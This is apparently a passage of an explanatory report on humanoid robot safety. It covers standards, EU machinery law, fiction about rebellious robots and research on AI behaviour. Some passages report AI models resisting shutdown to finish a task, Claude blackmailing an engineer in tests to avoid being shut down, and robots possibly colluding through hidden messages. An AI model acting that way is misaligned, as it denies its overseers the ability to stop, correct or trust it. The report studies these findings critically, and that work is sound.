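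Palisade's title attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks, and Google DeepMind also found that the models were trying to finish what they had started. The dispute is mainly over how worrying this is. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, so developers cannot rely on writing a special instruction for each case. One of the researchers replied that a goal given in an instruction can be overridden by another instruction, whereas a goal that a model carries from one situation to the next would be far more dangerous. The experiments show little sign of such persistent goals, though the team does not rule out a mild preference for staying on.

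An obvious next test for the robot dog is to press the button after the patrol has ended. If the resistance disappeared, the unfinished patrol would be the likely cause. Knowing this would not help someone who urgently needed to stop the robot during its patrol.

### Groups of robots acting without permission

The shutdown tests put one model in charge at a time. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots working in large numbers could also start to seek power, deceive people or collude, because such behaviour can help with an assigned task. They note that language models can hide messages in communication that looks normal. For robots to coordinate an unauthorised break-in this way, a capable language model would have to choose their actions over long periods, with an unmonitored channel to other robots and enough access to change its own orders or software. The movement layer would also have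 to carry out the plan, and in current tests it often can't pick the left-hand cup. Software alone could still unlock a door, disable a camera or send a whole group of robots the same bad command.

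## What safety engineering and law require

An instruction to stop works only if the model follows it, so safety engineers try not to rely on one. They assume that something will go wrong and design the machine so that nobody gets hurt when it does. Their methods come from factories and cars, and handle a broken encoder much better than a badly trained policy.

### How engineers handle faults

Safety engineering starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways a machine could injure someone, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and reduce the worst risks first. In a common version, failure mode and effects analysis, they go through the machine item by item. The entry for a humanoid's hip encoder might read "false angle reading, leg swings, bystander hit". They score each entry for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. Kolhar (2026), in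 *We know how to build smarter robots*, points out that a catastrophic failure scoring 10 × 1 × 1 gets the same overall score as a mild one scoring 1 × 1 × 10. Experienced engineers use judgement to correct for this, but he thinks judgement is less reliable with neural networks, whose failures depend on context. Kolhar tests robots at Figure, though he writes in a personal capacity.

Engineers can then add redundancy: a second encoder and a circuit that stops the leg when the two encoders disagree. They can cap the speed and force of a joint so a wrong command does less damage. They can also add a protective stop, which halts the machine if somebody opens a gate, for example. Standards rate such safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. For the most critical functions of industrial robots, ISO 10218 requires "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure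 per million hours.

These ratings measure failures, but a learned policy can hurt someone when nothing has failed. Suppose a humanoid walks past 20 people an hour, and its policy, running exactly as trained, steps into the path of one person in 10,000. The robot will walk into somebody about once every 500 hours. Adding a second encoder helps because two encoders rarely break at the same moment, but a second copy of the policy would make the same mistake as the first whenever it received the same input.

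### When everything works as built

Car makers faced this problem earlier and have a separate standard for each side of it. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning protection against harm from electronics and software that malfunction, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning protection against harm from a system that has no fault but is not good enough for the situation, or that people misuse in a foreseeable way. It applies, for example, when the camera works but the software mistakes the white side of a lorry for bright sky.

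Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for the conditions that trigger such errors, then improve the system or restrict its use. The H1 that thrashed under a crane probably did so because its feet were not on the floor. Preventing the balance policy from starting until the feet carried weight might have avoided the incident without retraining the policy.

A study group at the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, thinks humanoids need something similar. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the group's view that failures per hour is a poor measure of instability, because instability depends on what the robot is doing and where. But a car follows lanes and makes a limited set of manoeuvres, while buyers expect a humanoid to do almost anything. The group concedes that there are more combinations of task and surroundings than anyone could write tests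 for. Nobody has shown that a humanoid that does well in set tests will also do well in real work.

Feng and colleagues divide robot safety into three kinds, which the table applies to the imaginary kick at a trade fair.

| | Functional safety | Physical safety | Behavioural safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Failed parts and faulty programs | Harmful contact with people | Unsafe decisions in a world the robot perceives only in part |
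| Typical methods | Hazard analysis, redundancy | Limits on force and pressure | Monitoring in operation, documented safety arguments |
| Standards | IEC 61508, ISO 10218 | ISO/TS 15066, ISO 13482 | ISO 21448, UL 4600 |
| The trade-fair kick | The hip encoder reported a false angle | The leg hit the visitor too hard | A working policy swung the leg at the wrong moment |

A humanoid needs all three, because good decisions don't protect against a broken encoder. Behavioural safety is the newest and has the fewest settled rules.

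### Stopping a robot that has to balance

When an operator cuts the power to a fixed industrial arm, its brakes hold it in place, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. Locking its joints may not help, because most of the poses a robot passes through while walking are unstable. Prather and Keller therefore warn that a humanoid with its power off and its brakes on is not necessarily safe.

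The energy of a fall is easy to estimate. The Unitree G1, the model that kicked a child in Xinjiang, weighs about 32 kilograms. Assume that it is 1.3 metres tall, that its weight is spread evenly from head to foot, and that it topples from a standstill like a stiff plank, with its feet staying put. Its centre of mass then drops by half its height, which releases

$$E = mg\,\frac{h}{2} = 32 \times 9.81 \times 0.65 \approx 204 \text{ joules}.$$

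A 10-kilogram sack dropped from just over two metres has the same energy. For a plank turning about one end, the top lands at

$$v = \sqrt{3gh} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.81 \times 1.3} \approx 6.2 \text{ metres per second},$$

or 22 kilometres an hour. The mass cancels out of this formula, so a light robot's head comes down almost as fast as a heavy one's. Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 66 kilograms and 163 centimetres. On the same assumptions, it would release about 528 joules, 2.6 times as much as the G1, but its head would land only 12% faster.

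Starting from a lean of 5°, the G1 would take about 1.1 seconds to hit the ground, which is long enough for an alert adult to step aside but probably not for a toddler. In a real fall, a bystander might receive much less than 204 joules, because a robot whose joints go limp crumples at the knees and friction in its gears absorbs some of the energy. A robot that is running or falls from the top of a staircase has more energy.

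The IEEE group sketches five levels of response to an emergency stop, as examples for a future classification.

- Level 0 cuts all power at once.
- Level 1 applies brakes.
- Level 2 makes the robot curl up, whatever is around it.
- Level 3 has the robot look at its surroundings and plan the safest way to a stable state.
- Level 4 applies all the time: the robot moves only in ways that would make it fall away from people if the power failed.

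The higher levels protect bystanders better but need more software to work, while a power cut needs none. Level 3 relies on the cameras, the planning and the balance control, and a fault in any of these may be why somebody pressed the button. One compromise would give the robot two seconds to crouch before a separate circuit cuts the power, whether or not it has crouched. Factory machines already use this type of stop, a controlled halt followed by a power cut.

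### Safeguards outside the model

The timer is useful because it works even if the learned model is wrong. A separation zone also works in that case if a separate sensor, such as a laser scanner, detects people. In the IEEE group's example, a robot that detects someone inside its zone puts both feet on the ground and stops stepping, ideally in a pose from which it would fall away from the person. The zone's radius could match the robot's height, and the zone could extend farther in the direction of travel.

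In practice it has to be larger, because both sides keep moving while the robot settles. Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the G1 walks towards them at 1 metre per second, and it needs one second to plant its feet. The scanner must notice the person at

$$1.6 + 1.0 + 1.3 = 3.9 \text{ metres},$$

where the last figure is the robot's height. An outstretched arm would add to this. Unitree's advice for its body-copying system is two to three metres.

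Engineers can also give a robot a second, simpler controller that measures joint speed and force and overrides the policy when either is too high. This suits arms better than legs. A humanoid sometimes has to move a foot quickly to catch itself, so a limit strict enough to make kicks harmless might cause falls. Engineers also have no agreed figure for a safe impact. ISO/TS 15066 limits contact between people and collaborative robots to roughly the onset of pain, but it was written for fixed arms and for contact that is part of the job. According to Prather and Keller, nobody knows what the limits should be for humanoids, and accidental contact with bystanders is generally outside the document's scope.

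With a monitored stop, the motors stay on while a separate device checks that the robot stays still. A balancing robot always sways a little, so the device would have to tolerate small movements but react to a step. If the robot did take a step, the device would cut the power as a last resort, and the robot would fall.

A large enough zone, properly enforced, would probably have prevented the kicks in Xinjiang and Shaoxing, whatever caused them. But these safeguards measure distance, speed and force, and a slow, gentle movement can still do harm. A robot can hand a patient the wrong tablets, unplug a freezer or put a plastic bowl on a hot hob without exceeding any limit. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a sloping table. Filtering the robot's instructions for dangerous words would not catch this either, because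 "put the milk down" contains none.

Owners can lock the medicine cupboard and fit a cooker that switches itself off, but each of these barriers deals with one hazard that somebody foresaw. Keeping people and robots apart cannot protect an elderly person whom a robot must lift out of bed. The IEEE group considers this task beyond the present standard for collaborative robots.

### Standards for humanoids

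No international safety standard written for balancing robots is in force. The closest is ISO 25785-1, which ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed as a committee draft in June 2026. The project won approval in May 2025, which Kolhar mistakenly gives as the publication date. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, expects publication in about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. She says the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is. The draft therefore covers any industrial mobile robot that may fall when it loses power, including robot dogs and machines that balance on wheels.

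The existing standards leave a gap. ISO 10218-1, revised as ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers industrial robots and excludes places open to the public. According to the proposal for the new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not address industrial sites. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 calls for designs that minimise the danger of overturning, but Prather and Keller found that it refers to stability tests for wheelchairs. A new edition had reached its final draft in June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*.

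| Standard | Robots covered | State | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Industrial robots | Published in February 2025 | Places open to the public |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance | Committee draft in June 2026 | Homes and public places; robots that an operator steers entirely |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots | Final draft in June 2026 | Industrial sites, in the 2014 edition |

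ISO 25785-1 would therefore not have applied to the shows in Xinjiang and Shaanxi where robots hit children, even if it had been in force. Those robots fall under ISO 13482.

China is developing its own system of standards for humanoid robots. Draft guidelines open for comment from 25 August to 23 September 2026 call for common ways to test humanoids and grade their abilities, a unique identifier for each robot, and safety and ethics standards, according to Itacanotizie.it's *La Cina studia “100 standard” da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (2026). China aims to complete the system by 2028, with more than 200 companies helping to apply it.

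On 2 December 2026, the industry ministry went further and proposed a mandatory ethics standard. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that it would bar humanoids from encouraging emotional dependence and make them identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on. Users would have to agree in advance to any intimate physical contact. This rule would not have prevented the hug in Xi'an if the robot there simply missed a command. The reported proposal deals mainly with privacy, attachment and responsibility, and only a little with falls and kicks.

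### The EU Machinery Regulation and "self-evolving behaviour"

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It applies in full from 20 January 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1230*. The original text gave 14 January, which was later corrected, according to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess the six higher-risk categories listed in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. One is safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another is machines with such systems built in.

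Whether this applies to a humanoid depends first on whether the learned part performs a safety function. A network that recognises people and triggers a stop clearly does, while one that folds laundry does not. A balance policy is harder to classify, but Prather and Keller treat balancing as part of a humanoid's safety system, which would suggest it needs an outside assessment.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is also unclear. The term plainly covers the AGIBOT robots that received updated policies while they worked, but most humanoids run a policy that stays fixed after training. A narrow reading of the rule would exclude those humanoids, while a broad reading would cover any safety function developed through machine learning. The narrow reading would leave a large gap, because a robot with a fixed policy can also kick someone.

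Other duties apply to self-evolving machines in any case. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary from Europe's farm-machinery industry, explains that the risk assessment must cover how the machine will behave after it goes on sale, including where it moves and what tasks it does. Manufacturers must also ensure that the machine stores data each time its safety software makes a decision. The public accounts of most humanoid incidents lack such records, although data stored under this rule may not be published either.

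Makers of AI-controlled machines also faced duties under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A 2026 amendment removed most of the overlap with the machinery rules, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, with a target date of 2 August 2028. Until officially recognised standards exist, manufacturers have to assess risks against current technical standards. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

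### Whether new rules are needed

There is a good case for leaving the law as it is. Manufacturers must already assess a machine's foreseeable hazards, including a kick, whether it comes from a worn motor, a bad script or a badly chosen reward, so no special law on disobedient robots is necessary. Liability rules also apply whatever the cause. Under the EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Standards can also change faster than statutes. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, and Franklin argues that they become binding in practice once customers or regulators ask for certificates.

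Perlo and colleagues disagree, arguing that current rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars do not suit machines that act with great autonomy and keep learning. They call for compulsory testing and certification and for clearer liability. Kolhar points out that anyone can already buy a humanoid with no safety certificate for $14,000. Liu and colleagues also ask whether a humanoid that can do something safely should do it at all, and on whose authority, which machinery rules were not designed to address. Liability also applies only after someone is hurt, and the maker usually holds the logs that would show a defect.

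Even Perlo and colleagues warn that new laws could make robots less safe if legislators ignore the existing ones. They cited the confusing overlap between the AI Act and the machinery rules. The 2026 amendment has since removed much of that overlap.

A more practical problem with compulsory certification is that inspectors would have little to measure a robot against. Prather and Keller found no published standard method for testing a humanoid's balance, so buyers might trust a certificate issued now more than they should. Certification has to wait for such tests, but a duty to preserve a robot's logs after an injury and give them to an independent investigator could start sooner, because it doesn't require agreement on how stable a humanoid should be.

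## Fiction about humanoid machines that turn on people

Novelists and screenwriters were inventing reasons for robots to hurt people long before anyone could build a humanoid that walked. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) traces imagined machines back to the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus makes loyal golden handmaidens to help at his forge. In Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), the inhabitants destroy their machines for fear that the machines will become conscious and supplant people, according to a page from Aberystwyth University.

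In the stories below, machines harm people because they revolt, break down, or follow an instruction to a harmful end. The last two causes look more like what real robots have done, although people who worry about robots usually think of revolt.

### Revolt

Galluzzo's *The Singularity in the 1790s* calls Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) arguably the first work of science fiction, though its creature is not a machine. Victor Frankenstein builds the creature from dead tissue, brings it to life and runs away because he cannot bear the sight of it. The creature learns to speak by secretly listening to a family, but when it approaches them hoping for friendship, they drive it out. It kills Victor's young brother, then tells Victor, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," and asks him to make it a companion. When Victor destroys the half-finished companion, the creature kills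 his friend and his bride.

The cause is rejection, which can only have this effect on a being that can suffer from it. The Saratov shop video looks similar, but a hidden colleague with a remote control could have produced that scene without the robot feeling any resentment.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. His robots, made of artificial flesh, look and act human. Richardson (2013), in *The truth is no stranger than fiction when it comes to robots*, reads them as political figures, assembly-line products that let Čapek write about the dehumanising of society. In the play, governments arm the robots as soldiers. The robots eventually kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands, as they do.

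Čapek's characters argue about the cause much as people now argue about robot videos. Early in the play, a manager says that robots occasionally throw down whatever they are holding, stand still and grind their teeth. He considers this a defect and has such robots destroyed. Helena, a visitor who wants to free the robots, thinks it is a sign of a soul. Neither suggests a way to find out who is right. Later, a scientist confesses that he made some robots more sensitive at Helena's request, but a colleague objects that he altered only a few hundred, far too few to explain a worldwide revolt.

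In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), a programmer named Caleb spends a week judging whether a humanoid called Ava has a mind. Ava convinces him that she cares for him, and he helps her escape. She kills her maker, Nathan, and leaves Caleb locked in the house. Nathan had picked Caleb to test whether she could manipulate someone into freeing her. He also planned to wipe her memory and build a better model.

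Like Ava, the language model in the robot dog experiment had a reason and an opportunity to resist shutdown, but its only goal was to finish a patrol, whereas Ava deceives a man for days so that she can live outside. Language models without bodies have behaved more like Ava in simulated offices, where some resorted to blackmail, though they usually made their threats by email.

### Breakdown

Michael Crichton's film *Westworld* (1973) takes place in an amusement park where guests can shoot humanoid gunslingers. Malfunctions spread through the park like an infection. A supervisor says other computers designed some of the machines, so the staff don't know exactly how they work. The managers keep the park open, and a gunslinger kills one guest and hunts another. When the staff cut the power, they are locked in the control room and suffocate, while the robots keep running on stored energy.

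Much of this has held up well. Engineers who train a policy cannot tell how it will behave by inspecting its millions of parameters either. Robots with copies of the same policy share its flaws from the start rather than passing them to one another, and a group that receives pooled updates, like the 16 AGIBOT robots, could all receive a bad one. The power cut is a good example of a badly designed emergency stop, because it disabled the people and left the machines running.

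The gunslinger is less convincing. When the suspended H1 malfunctioned, it thrashed without direction and could have hurt only someone within reach. The gunslinger follows one man across the park, which requires working sensors, good balance and a persistent goal. The film attributes this to a breakdown, but the gunslinger behaves like a machine in revolt.

### Instructions followed to a harmful end

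In the film *M3GAN* (2022), an engineer at a toy company builds a child-sized humanoid for her orphaned niece and tells it to protect the girl from physical and emotional harm, but the instruction doesn't cover anyone else's safety. The robot kills a neighbour's dog that bit the girl, and then the neighbour. A boy who bullied her dies while running away from it.

The robot in *I Am Mother* (2019) is tasked with ensuring the survival of the human species but gives no weight to individuals. *Reading Robots* (DeFalco, 2025) describes how the robot raises a girl with apparent tenderness while the system behind it kills the people it judges unworthy.

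Engineers would recognise this pattern from reward hacking. The simulated care robot that pressed far too hard on a patient's arm was also pursuing a goal that somebody had set, but it had no plan to hurt anyone. M3GAN hides evidence and acts when there are no witnesses, so it evidently understands that people would object. By the end it has also turned on the engineer and the girl, and it announces that it now serves itself. The film starts with an instruction taken too far and ends with a revolt, perhaps because a revolt is more dramatic.

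### Asimov's laws and the "Frankenstein complex"

Isaac Asimov had grown tired of stories in which robots destroyed their makers, and he called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex". He argued that robots would have safeguards, just as knives have handles. His short story "Runaround" (1942) sets out three such safeguards.

1. A robot may not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by failing to act.
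2. It must obey people's orders, unless that would break the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

In the story, two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair their protection against the sun. They give the order casually. Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened its Third Law. The area around the selenium pool is dangerous to the robot, and the engineers find it running in circles around the pool and reciting comic opera.

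As written, the laws are a ranking, and obedience should beat self-protection every time. But in Speedy's brain they act more like opposing forces, whose strength matters as well as their rank. Suppose the order pulls with a constant strength $A$, and the danger pushes back with strength $B/r$ at a distance of $r$ metres from the pool. The two cancel at

$$r = \frac{B}{A}.$$

With the invented values $A = 2$ and $B = 20$, Speedy circles at 10 metres. A firmer order, with $A = 4$, would bring it to 5 metres. The engineers use acid to increase the danger, hoping to drive Speedy back to them, but it only settles into a new balance, just as doubling $B$ moves the circle out to 20 metres. One of them finally walks into danger himself, and the First Law outweighs everything else.

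This plot is the closest of these to documented robot behaviour. A common steering method treats the target as attracting the robot and each obstacle as repelling it, and the robot can get stuck where the two forces cancel. Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards in the same way. A designer may write "safety first" in the manual but give safety a weight that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh.

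Other Asimov stories show different gaps in his Laws of Robotics. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), an irritated man tells a robot to get lost, and it obeys by hiding among dozens of identical robots. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), a detective works out that robots can commit a murder without breaking the First Law as they understand it. One robot adds poison to a liquid without knowing what the liquid is for, and another serves the drink.

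Asimov's laws fail in these stories because they rely on words such as "harm" and "order", which a robot has to interpret with limited knowledge. A robot that hands someone the wrong tablets would have the same difficulty. Asimov needed the laws to fail, because a robot that always behaved would have given him no puzzle to write about. His plots are therefore good evidence that such rules can go wrong, but they don't show how often this would happen.

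### Astro Boy and the friendlier tradition

Japan's best-known robot is Astro Boy (Mighty Atom in Japanese), a powerful child hero who defends people. Osamu Tezuka created him in 1951. The robotics researcher Heather Knight describes Japanese robots as "cute and cuddly" and American ones as "scary", citing *The Terminator* and *RoboCop* (Anime News Network, 2014). She attributes part of the difference to Shinto, in which objects can have spirits.

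In *Who Is Afraid of the Humanoid?*, Frédéric Kaplan, then at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, compared aspects of Japanese culture with the main Western myths and novels about artificial beings. According to an article from the Goethe-Institut, he explains attitudes to humanoids by how a society views natural and man-made things. In his account, Shinto and Buddhism blur the boundary between them, so a humanoid does not violate the natural order. Where people draw that boundary sharply, they see making artificial humans as a transgression, and the makers in their stories are punished for it. An essay in Philosophy Now goes further and treats religion as the underlying influence on how each culture sees technology.

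This explanation seems too simple given Astro Boy's own story. A scientist builds him to replace a dead son, then rejects him and sells him to a circus because he cannot grow. Frankenstein wrongs his creature in almost the same way, but another professor takes Astro Boy in and he turns out well. This suggests that the two traditions differ less in the fears they express than in whether anyone repairs the harm done by the creator. People also fear robots within the series. Buljan's *The Uncanny and the Robot in the Astro Boy Episode “Franken”* discusses a 2003 episode in which people flee from a robot that is only looking for a lost friend and spare parts.

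Western audiences have also had WALL-E and the gentle medical robot of *Big Hero 6*, which are exceptions to a theory based on religion. In *Uncanny Valets*, Rees suggests politics, industry and history as other possible reasons for the difference between East and West. Kaplan called his article a preliminary exploration, and researchers have since tried to measure the difference he described. Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn, who based a questionnaire on his idea of a "Frankenstein syndrome", note that earlier comparisons between countries gave conflicting results. The robots popular in a country's fiction may therefore be a poor guide to how its people feel about real ones.

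### What 300 works can and cannot show

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works, some of them non-fiction, and sorted the main hopes and fears about AI into four pairs. In each pair, the hope can turn into the fear if people lose control. The last column of the table adds examples from the stories above.

| Hope | Matching fear | Example |
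|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | Victor Frankenstein dreams of abolishing disease |
| Ease: a life without work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | The robots in *R.U.R.* do all the work, and people stop having children |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils desires | Alienation: people no longer needing each other | M3GAN takes over the care of a grieving child |
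| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning on people | Governments in *R.U.R.* arm the robots, which later kill nearly everyone |

Only one of the four fears, uprising, involves machines that attack people. It is paired with the wish to use machines against others. In *R.U.R.*, for example, people gave the robots their weapons.

A survey of this fiction shows which fears are current and how writers reason about them. Szollosy, in *Living machines in our cultural imagination*, thinks that fiction has left the public hopelessly misinformed about robots, but that it reveals real anxieties, some of them two centuries old and rooted in industrialisation. Voss (2021), in *More Than Machines?*, argues that visions from science fiction shape how the public, the media and policy makers discuss robots. A legislator who pictures the Terminator may write rules about rebellion and overlook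 the risk of a robot falling over.

Stories can't show how likely a robot uprising is, however many there are, because writers choose events that hold an audience, and years of uneventful housework would not. Detail can also mislead. The robot's escape in *Ex Machina* requires that it can plan, that it wants to leave, that a person is willing to help and that there is a way through the doors. If each of these had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%. Yet each detail makes the story easier to believe, because the audience can see how one thing leads to the next.

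Fiction is more useful at the start of a hazard analysis, when engineers list what could go wrong. In 1942, Asimov described a robot caught between two rules, and in 1973, *Westworld* showed machines that kept running after the power was cut. Stories can suggest hazards to include, but engineers need tests and records to estimate how often they occur.

### From science fiction to robot research

DeFalco notes that engineers often name *Star Wars*, Asimov's novels and Pixar films as sources for how their robots look and behave. She quotes the robot ethicist Alan Winfield, who calls the connection between fiction and robotics both a blessing and a curse. Fiction gives roboticists ideas and motivation, but it also leads the public to judge their machines against imaginary ones and conclude that the field has failed.

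In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) of Google DeepMind built a test from science fiction. They asked a language model to list science-fiction works in which a machine makes an important decision. It listed 824 titles, including 95 scientific books. For each decision, the model described the situation, what the machine did and what else it could have done. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

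People labelled only a small part of this material. Three raters judged 264 answers to 51 questions drawn from *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The main results use the 189 answers on which the raters all agreed. The researchers then asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, to judge the same answers, with and without a set of written rules. In a second version, they also told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad.

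| Who or what decided | Agreement with the raters | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| The machines in the stories | 21.2% | Does not apply |
| Random guessing | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| Gemini without rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with "do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws, revised once by a model | 95.8% | 45.0% |
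| Gemini with 128 rules drawn from fiction, revised ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The Three Laws did better here than in Asimov's stories. One automatic revision raised the ordinary score by nearly five points but lowered the score in the hostile version by almost 26, so a change that looks like an improvement can weaken a rule against misuse. The 128 rules performed best, but at about 309,000 characters, the length of a short novel, they are hard to check. Some of the raw rules reflected fiction's emphasis on conflict. One rule, derived from *R.U.R.*, barred a robot from starting violence except in self-defence, and the revision process had to close that loophole.

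The gap between 21.2% and 79.4% is much less impressive than it looks. Writers often have machines make bad decisions for the sake of the plot, so almost any sensible judge would do better than the machines in these stories. The figure for the stories also rests on at most a few dozen decisions. Gemini's rise to 95.8% is partly due to an easier question, because with rules it had to judge whether an answer broke them rather than whether the answer was desirable. The language model also worked from memory rather than from the texts, and made mistakes. It said that Skynet, the defence system in *The Terminator*, launched a nuclear strike to preserve the planet, but in the film Skynet sees people as a threat to itself.

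Sermanet and colleagues also had a model label the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. Misread instructions came first at 14.8%, followed by sacrificing some people for a greater total benefit (14.6%), conflicting goals (11.9%) and poor judgement of risk (11.3%). Self-preservation accounted for only 5.1%. If the labels are right, science fiction is more interested in bad instructions than its reputation suggests. But none of the ten commonest labels covers mistreatment, so it is unclear where the model would have put *R.U.R.*

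The researchers conclude that misread instructions are an unrealistic plot device, because a model with broad abilities would understand what people meant. The robot tests give reasons to doubt this. Gemini only judged written answers, which is easier than acting well. A robot's planner could understand a request correctly while the policy that moves its arms repeats a familiar task, as π0.5 often did.

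### Stories as training data

The text used to train language models includes science fiction and articles about dangerous AI. A model might therefore learn from stories about murderous machines how an AI is supposed to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four small language models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most writing about AI removed, including stories about villains such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

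Each model then answered thousands of two-choice questions in which one choice was harmful but tempting for an AI with aims of its own. In one question, a model designing its successor could secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The researchers wrote the artificial documents to match one group of questions and held back a second group to test whether the effect would carry over.

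| Training text | Harmful choices, matched questions | Harmful choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad examples make a model behave worse is weak. A model choosing at random between two options would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that its choices had become closer to random rather than more malicious. The rise also appeared only on questions for which the model had seen matching documents, an average of about 2,780 per question. Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to other questions.

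Before release, developers usually train a model further to make it helpful and safe. After a simple version of this training, the model with the added bad examples made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But when they added the bad examples near the end of the initial training, harmful choices remained more common after the further training. Each model came from a single training run, and all were far smaller than the leading commercial models.

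Filtering out existing writing about AI is the most direct test of whether that writing has an effect, and it did help. But the filter removed news and technical papers as well as novels, and the artificial documents also mixed fiction with research papers and lectures. The experiment therefore cannot separate the influence of *The Terminator* from that of safety researchers who write about deceptive AI.

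Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has blamed fiction more directly. In its tests, Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer at a fictional company to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that the model treated the scene as the opening of a dramatic story and played the AI as it expected an AI to behave. They write that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. In a related sabotage test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), omits the "most likely".

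The researchers mainly blamed gaps in Claude's safety training, which consisted largely of conversations and barely covered situations in which the model could act. Without relevant training, the model fell back on what it had learned earlier. Further training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This does not prove that stories about malicious AI caused the problem, since the admirable examples might have helped whatever the cause. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, with no fiction about AI, worked at least as well on a set of similar tests.

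None of these experiments involved a robot. If stories affect how a humanoid behaves, they would do so through the language model that chooses its tasks, or through a vision-language-action model built on a network first trained on internet text. A walking policy trained only on joint angles and simulated floors has no text to learn from, so fiction cannot explain any kicks it produces.

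## Experiments and surveys on fear of human-like robots

The best-known explanation for the fear of humanoids concerns how they look, though people often blame films. In 1970 Masahiro Mori, a professor of robotics at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed that people like a robot more as it comes to resemble a human, until it looks almost lifelike. At that point, he thought, liking abruptly turns into revulsion, and it recovers only when the likeness becomes perfect. On a graph of liking against human likeness, the drop looks like a valley. The first authorised English translation, *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), appeared more than 40 years later, but *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012) traces the English name to a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt.

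Mori's examples included industrial and toy robots, puppets, theatre masks, artificial limbs and corpses. He also expected movement to strengthen the reaction, so an android (a robot with skin, hair and clothes, built to pass for a person) would be more disturbing when it moved than when it sat still. He drew the curve from his own experience, without measurements. *No Place for Robots*, a critical rereading of the Japanese original, describes the idea as his reason for advising against very human-like robots, and notes that it has since come to be treated almost as a natural law.

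### Two meta-analyses with different answers

Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, pooled 72 studies that had tested for the effect. To compare studies that used different scales, they divided each difference between two average ratings, $m_1$ and $m_2$, by the typical spread of the answers, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_1 + s_2)}.$$

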